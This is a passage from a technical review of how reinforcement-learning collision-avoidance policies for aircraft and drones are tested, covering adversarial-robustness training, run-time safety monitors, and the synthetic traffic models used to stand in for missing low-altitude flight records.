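A designer can also train a policy for the worst case in a set of possible environments. If that set includes the real one, the real collision risk cannot exceed the calculated worst case, which is a much stronger guarantee than Te. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) includes a test problem of this kind, in which an adversarial aircraft may manoeuvre arbitrarily. But its learning experiments use a grid of only 15 by 15 squares, so they are better evidence for the mathematics than for safety in flight.

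The adversary can attack the sensors instead of steering the intruder. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance*, trained drones that avoid one another by changing speed on two 10 km routes that cross and later merge. With probability R, an adversary replaced the true state, S, with

$$\tilde S=S-\kappa\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla V(S)\big)$$

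Here V is a network's estimate of future reward, and κ is the largest error allowed in each quantity, including 60 m in each horizontal coordinate. One drone's reported position relative to another could therefore be wrong by up to 170 m, while an NMAC meant a distance of 100 m or less.

Zongo and colleagues tested policies in the BlueSky simulator against an adversary that corrupts some of the policy's observations. A policy trained without the adversary kept near mid-air collisions (NMACs) close to zero until the adversary corrupted about 25% of observations. Training with the adversary raised this threshold to about 35%. At 95%, the policy trained without the adversary had about 18 NMACs per simulated run, and the one trained with it had about five. They did not test the policies in a second simulator, on recorded traffic or in flight.

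The adversary simulated by Zongo and colleagues chooses the observation that the network rates worst, which would usually make an intruder appear closer than it is, but an attacker who wanted a collision might make the intruder appear further away. The simulated errors are also independent from one second to the next. Zongo and colleagues expect the robust policy's advantage to shrink against a real attacker who gradually shifts the reported position away from the true one.

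They also prove a limit on how much reward the policy can lose:

$$\text{loss}\le\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{2B}$$

B measures how much corrupted observations change the policy's choices, Q_max is the largest possible size of the total reward, and γ is the discount factor. With their γ of 0.99, R = 0.35 and an assumed B of 0.01, the limit is 4.9 Q_max, which guarantees nothing because no policy can lose more than 2 Q_max. Like the Te bound, the formula is useful only when the mismatch is tiny.

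### Monitors for unfamiliar situations

If training cannot cover every situation, a separate monitor can detect unexpected behaviour and hand control to a simpler system. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) recommends this because engineers cannot trace a network's code back to design requirements. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) applies the idea to formation flight, where a conventional safety system prevents collisions while a reinforcement-learning autopilot flies the aircraft. Osipychev and colleagues also say their policy needs a monitor, which would measure how far the flight departs from the policy's predictions, then request a new route or switch to a backup.

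Collision avoidance leaves little time to detect that a prediction is wrong. Suppose a monitor compares the intruder's position with the predicted one and, to avoid false alarms from sensor noise, reacts only to differences above 150 m. The turning intruder in the earlier example would take about ten seconds to deviate that far. In that time, two aircraft flying head-on at 60 m/s each would close about 1,200 m.

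The backup must also work from whatever position the learned policy leaves the aircraft in. If the monitor catches 90% of failures in time and the backup resolves 80% of those, 28% of all failures remain.

Another possible warning sign is a sudden fall in the agent's own estimate of future reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study from the British research programme Project Bluebird, considers this in a hypothetical live trial of an agent that would advise human controllers. The agent trained on clean simulated data, but live radar data may be noisy, late or missing. The case study cautions that a low estimate does not necessarily mean failure, and that engineers would have to check it against real outcomes. The estimate also comes from a network trained in the same simulator, so it may be wrong in the unfamiliar situations where a warning is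 most needed.

### What would settle the dispute

Li, Cone, Zongo and their colleagues all tested only in simulation. In a better test, researchers would freeze a policy and try it on recorded encounters and scripted flights that were not used to train the policy, build its simulator or choose its rewards. They would publish their predictions beforehand, including how often the policy will alert and how far apart the aircraft will pass in each kind of encounter.

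They should also test a second policy, trained against intruders that always hold their course. This policy should do worse when intruders turn. If there were no clear difference between the two policies' results, the test would be too weak to show that the first simulator was realistic enough.

The researchers would start with recorded encounters because these are inexpensive and varied. With 1,628 encounters, the number EUROCONTROL replayed in its ACAS Xa study, they could measure an alert rate of 20% to within about two percentage points. But a recorded intruder cannot react to a new manoeuvre, so the flights would focus on reactions. Intruder pilots could fly at a safe vertical distance and turn at randomly chosen moments, while the software treated the aircraft as being at the same altitude.

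Recent tests of conventional avoidance systems show a practical way to test learned policies in flight. Reliable Robotics' *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report* describes flights around Hollister Airport in California, where a Cessna 208B collected data for the FAA on a system that includes ACAS Xr. The tests involved remote pilots and simulated aircraft, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (2026). A simulated intruder can fly straight at a real aircraft without endangering anyone, but its behaviour is again only as realistic as its model.

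If the first policy performed as predicted and the second failed as expected, the case for training in fitted simulators would be much stronger, at least for behaviour common enough to appear in the tests. If the first policy did well on the recordings but did not perform as predicted in flight, the most likely causes would be sensors, aircraft dynamics or how real pilots react, and more of the usual radar data would not fix those.

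## Can simulation represent traffic that has barely been recorded?

Hardly any of the usual radar data exist for delivery drones and air taxis. Yet reinforcement learning appeals most to the builders of these aircraft, which may meet several intruders at once and can slow down or turn as well as climb. Helicopters and light aircraft already fly in the same low airspace, but radar measures their positions poorly near the ground. Other aircraft there, such as gliders and ultralights, may not carry a transponder.

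Researchers have tried five substitutes for the missing records.

| Substitute | Where the simulated traffic comes from | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model borrowed from other aircraft | Radar tracks of aircraft flying by visual rules | Flight below 500 ft, differences between aircraft types, aircraft without transponders |
| Crowdsourced position broadcasts | A community network of ground receivers | Aircraft without ADS-B, flights out of the receivers' range |
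| Routes drawn from maps | Power lines, railways, roads and similar features | Deliveries, flying heights, how often anyone flies each route |
| Expert judgement | A specialist's choices between simulated flights | Whatever the specialist does not expect |
| Generative models | Recorded tracks, mostly of airliners near airports | Aircraft absent from the recordings and, usually, reactions between aircraft |

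### Position broadcasts and borrowed models

Lincoln Laboratory's older uncorrelated model stops at 500 ft above the ground because radar positions are too uncertain below that. For its newer models, the laboratory used data from the OpenSky Network, whose receivers pick up ADS-B broadcasts from aircraft. The broadcast positions usually come from satellite navigation, so these models reach down to 50 ft. Each broadcast also includes the aircraft's unique address, which national registers link to an aircraft type. The laboratory could therefore fit separate models to helicopters, single-engine aeroplanes and multi-engine aeroplanes.

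*Processing of Crowdsourced Observations of Aircraft in a High Performance Computing Environment* (Weinert, Underhill and colleagues, 2020) describes the data, which cover about 254,000 flight hours between 50 and 5,000 ft, extracted from 3.9 billion position reports from 85 Mondays between February 2018 and June 2020. Helicopters flew only about 26,000 of those hours, fewer than 5,000 of them below 500 ft. Using Mondays excluded nearly all weekend flying, and private pilots may behave differently on weekends. The fitted models don't include where or when traffic was heaviest.

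In *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes*, Underhill and Weinert (2021) tested whether the older radar model could stand in for particular types of aircraft. They generated a million three-minute flights from each of seven models and measured how often flights from two models fell into the same bins. By their own judgement, they treated an overlap of 85% as strong agreement and 50% or less as poor.

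| Type compared with the radar model | Overlap at the start of the flight | Overlap in later manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| Single-engine aeroplanes | At least 74% for every pair of variables | 90% for acceleration, 98% for vertical rate, 99% for turn rate |
| Helicopters | Only 50% for altitude and airspace class, and for speed and altitude | 88% for acceleration, 93% for vertical rate, 95% for turn rate |
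| Multi-engine aeroplanes | Below 50% for most pairs of variables | Above 90% for turn rate, but stronger accelerations and faster climbs and descents |

The radar model was a good substitute for single-engine aeroplanes but a poor one for multi-engine types. Helicopters manoeuvred much like the aircraft in the radar model but flew lower and slower. More than half of the helicopter observations were between 500 and 1,200 ft, compared with less than a quarter for any other type.

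High overlap in manoeuvres is weaker evidence than it looks, because most aircraft fly straight and level most of the time. If helicopters spent 5% of their time in steep turns that light aeroplanes never made, their manoeuvres could still overlap by 95%, yet those turns might be the only ones an avoidance system has trouble with. Underhill and Weinert caution that the frequency and size of manoeuvres may differ between types.

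Aircraft without transponders remain the largest gap. Lincoln Laboratory had checked its radar model against echoes from such aircraft, but could not repeat the check with OpenSky data. Underhill and Weinert therefore assume that each type flies much the same way with or without a transponder, though they are less confident about this for multi-engine aeroplanes. The close match between radar and OpenSky data for single-engine aeroplanes suggests that ADS-B makes little difference to how people fly them. But every aircraft in both data sets had a transponder, so the match can't show whether aircraft without one fly the same way.

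Underhill and Weinert recommend testing a low-altitude avoidance system against all the type-specific models and requiring it to perform adequately on each. Without data on traffic density, they see little justification for giving one model more weight than another. Before 2018, most such simulations used only the radar model.

Amazon's engineers used some of these models for *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*. They generated tracks for helicopters, aeroplanes and ultralights with software that Lincoln Laboratory released in 2021, then turned each track to a random heading and moved it into the drone's path. They had to write their own balloon model because the published one lacks the accelerations and turn rates that their simulator needs.

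Balloons accounted for 566 of the 980 collisions without avoidance, and the drone avoided all but one of these. The overall risk ratio was 3.5% with the better of two ways of choosing a manoeuvre, but it rises to 8.0% if the balloons are left out. The 3.5% figure therefore depends heavily on how many balloons the engineers included, a number they did not base on real traffic.

Turning tracks to random headings also removes any tendency to follow roads or railways. If real helicopters and drones both follow these routes, they will meet more often than they do in the simulation.

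### Drone routes from maps

Weinert (2020), in *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data*, studied encounters between two drones. Drones did not yet routinely fly beyond their pilots' sight, so there were no recorded encounters to use. Weinert assumed that many would inspect infrastructure, and used public maps to calculate how close their routes might come:

1. Download the positions of power lines, railways, major roads, pipelines, wind turbines, tall obstacles and golf courses.
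2. Place a point every 500 ft along each line or boundary.
3. For each point on a railway, for example, find the nearest point on a road, up to 60 nautical miles away.
4. Collect these distances for every pair of features in each of 16 American states and territories.

The distance calculations covered about 2.7 trillion pairs of points. In California, half the points along railways are within 0.61 nautical miles of a major road, while the average distance from a railway to a wind turbine is 27 miles. The spacing of the points hardly matters, since placing them every 100 ft in California changed none of the average distances by more than about 4%.

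The maps cause larger errors. One source lists the towers that carry power lines as separate obstacles, so the method counts a line and its towers as two neighbouring inspection sites. This makes typical distances look too short. Weinert also left out farms because the maps covered them poorly.

Designers can use the results to choose which kinds of encounter to simulate, but not how often to simulate them. If a railway and a road are half a mile apart, the method records half a mile whether drones inspect them every hour or once a year. Weinert suggests adding frequencies once drone flights become routine. The method also covers only horizontal distance, and the study did not include homes, where delivery drones fly.

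### Asking an expert

There were no records of air taxi traffic when *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, 2019) proposed using expert judgement to model how air taxis land. The paper treated each landing as a Markov decision process with three unknown penalties, for acceleration, abrupt changes in acceleration, and speed near the ground.

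The program shows an expert two sets of simulated landings, a and b, produced with different penalties, and asks which looks more realistic. If w stands for a possible set of penalties and R for the average reward of a set of landings, the program assumes that

$$P(\text{expert chooses } a\mid w)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_w(a)-R_w(b))}}$$

After each answer, the method gives more weight to the penalties that would have made that answer likely. About 40 answers, or 15 minutes of an expert's time, were enough to come close to the right penalties.

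But the "expert" in this test was a program that answered according to penalties the researchers had chosen. The method still came close when the program gave the wrong answer 20% of the time, but it failed at 30%. The test therefore shows that the method can recover a reasonably consistent opinion. Only flights can show whether an expert's opinion of air taxis is correct.

The expert also does not control how often simulated aircraft do something unusual. The finished model chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(λQ(a)), and its designer sets λ. If two actions have values that differ by 1, the model chooses the worse one 12% of the time with λ = 2, but only 0.7% of the time with λ = 5. Unusual manoeuvres would be about 18 times as common with λ = 2, which could greatly change the estimated collision risk.

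### Tracks from generative models

A generative model learns from recorded flights and produces new ones. In *Application of AI to Collision Risk Safety Analysis*, Shortle, Aref and Sherry (2024) trained one on 2,356 arrivals to a runway in Atlanta. Their network compresses a real "seed" track into 30 numbers, varies them at random and expands the result into a new track. They judged realism by comparing the synthetic and real tracks on length, sideways deviation, and the spread of positions, heights and speeds near the runway.

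They concluded that using a twentieth of the real tracks as seeds was enough to reproduce these distributions. But the network had already trained on all 2,356 tracks, so this result does not show that about 120 recorded flights would be enough for a new type of aircraft. Shortle and colleagues left pairs of aircraft and abnormal events to future work.

They also propose training a network on an existing arrival procedure, then adapting it to a new one with a few tracks from a flight simulator. *Learning to Land Anywhere* (2025) studies a similar transfer between airports, using different fractions of the available Dublin data. Adapting a model from one airport's arrivals to another's is a much smaller change than adapting it from airliners to air taxis.

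Even a single aircraft's track can be hard to generate realistically. In *Synthetic Aircraft Trajectory Generation Using Time-Based VQ-VAE*, Murad and Ruocco (2025) generated whole flights from Amsterdam to Milan and tested them in the BlueSky simulator. The simulated aircraft mostly followed the intended paths, but their timing often differed. Some of the generated flights had implausibly high speeds. The generated flights also varied less than real ones and probably included too few rare events, which matter most for collision avoidance.

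Different tests of realism can also give conflicting results. In *Aircraft Trajectory Dataset Augmentation in Latent Space* (2025), blending pairs of real flights produced tracks that closely resembled real ones but were less useful for training prediction models. Extrapolating beyond real flights had the opposite result. Motte, Olive and Morio (2025), in *Conditional Variational Autoencoders for aircraft type-specific trajectory generation*, say that such methods have proved useful for estimating collision risk, but that the tracks they generate are often less physically realistic.

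Collision avoidance also requires realistic pairs of aircraft. *DiTSG* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) generates all the aircraft in a scene together, so that each track depends on the others. Its data are 991,665 two-minute scenes of arrivals at Incheon airport in South Korea, recorded in 2024, with the last tenth kept for testing. The distances between generated aircraft closely matched those between real ones.

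The match was worse for the closest pairs. No real test scene contained two aircraft within both 3 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 ft vertically of each other, but 0.101% of generated scenes did. The test scenes overlap because a new one starts every six seconds. Even if only one in 20 counts as independent, leaving about 5,000, finding no such pair puts the real rate below roughly 0.06% with 95% confidence. The generator therefore probably produces too many close pairs, and a controller trained on them would partly learn to handle the generator's mistakes.

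Yoon and colleagues plan to add explicit separation constraints. These would make the scenes more realistic but remove the kind of encounter needed to train a collision avoidance system.

Researchers can also construct close encounters from separate tracks. *From Vessel Trajectories to Safety-Critical Encounter Scenarios* (2026) does this for ships, keeping only pairs that meet within set limits on distance and angle. This produces many dangerous cases, but their frequency depends on the chosen limits, not on real traffic.

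### How traffic models age

Even a model built from good data describes only the period when the data were recorded. In the OpenSky data, multi-engine aeroplanes flew 42% of the low-altitude hours in 2019 but 24% in March to June 2020, while the helicopters' share rose from 10% to 14%. Some of this change may be seasonal, but the number of position reports per hour also fell by about half, which Weinert and colleagues suggest was due to the pandemic. A single model of all low-altitude traffic could have become outdated within months. Separate models for each aircraft type would have stayed accurate for longer if each type still flew the same way.

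As traffic grows, the number of encounters rises faster than the number of flights. Ten drones in an area form 45 possible pairs, and 100 drones form 4,950, so ten times the traffic creates 110 times as many pairs. Encounters with several intruders increase even faster, and a pairwise model omits them.

The traffic that OpenSky records will also change as more aircraft carry ADS-B, even if nobody flies differently. Avoidance systems become outdated too. Katz and colleagues explain that TCAS relies on 1990s assumptions about aircraft performance and traffic density, and that needless alerts have become a problem as traffic has grown.

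A new avoidance system also changes the traffic around it, as Li and colleagues found with simulated drones. Once many aircraft carry the system, records of ordinary flight will include its manoeuvres. CREME's developers could remove crews' responses to TCAS from their data where the radar had also received the advisory. A learned controller that makes frequent small course changes might leave no such marker unless it recorded its commands. Engineers fitting a new model to the recorded tracks could then mistake the controller's manoeuvres for normal flying.

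### Refitting models and limiting where aircraft fly

Supporters of fitted models reply that engineers can update the models and restrict aircraft to conditions that the records cover. Updating a model takes fairly little computing. Lincoln Laboratory's software can add new days of OpenSky data without reprocessing the old ones, and the initial sorting of all 85 days took about 348 hours of computing time, shared among 512 processors.

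The larger task comes afterwards, when engineers have to retest the controller and perhaps retrain it. Under the Delft proposal, a retrained controller at the highest safety level would also need a new certificate. Updates always come after the traffic has changed, so they help least when it changes quickly.

Restricting flights to recorded conditions is more practical for delivery drones than for airliners, because a delivery company can choose its neighbourhoods, hours and heights. It could begin where receivers have good low-altitude coverage and other traffic is light. But the receivers would not detect an ultralight without ADS-B, so an area with no recorded traffic isn't necessarily empty. Air taxis may have no recorded conditions to stay within, so their first operators would have to collect the records themselves, perhaps with a pilot on board. Those flights would show little about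 how air taxis behave when there are many of them.

### What would settle the dispute

Drone and air-taxi operators would have to supply each aircraft's position every second, its planned route and every avoidance command. Analysts could then separate normal flying from avoidance. An aviation authority would need to combine the logs, because one company's records may show only one side of an encounter with another company's drone.

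The authority would also need ground radar or cameras at a sample of low-altitude sites, running on both weekdays and weekends. These could detect aircraft without transponders, which neither OpenSky nor the operators' logs would reliably include. Comparing the radar or camera detections with those records would show what share of traffic is missing and whether the missing aircraft fly differently.

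Researchers could then test the substitutes by publishing predictions from a borrowed model, a map-based model and an expert's model before a new type of aircraft enters service, and comparing them with the flights recorded afterward. The predictions might include how often two aircraft will pass within 1,000 ft and how often one will turn in the last 30 seconds. If one method predicted well for several new types, regulators would have good reason to accept it for the next. If all of them failed, each new type would need its own flight records before a simulator could provide evidence of the aircraft's safety.

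The authority should time later checks by how many encounters it has recorded, because small samples can miss important changes. It would need about 500 independent encounters to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the helicopters' share from 10% to 14%, at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 10,000 to detect a dangerous manoeuvre rising from one encounter in 1,000 to two. At 100 encounters a day, it could check the mix of aircraft every week but would need more than three months of records to check for such rare manoeuvres. It should also start a new check whenever routes, equipment or avoidance software change substantially.
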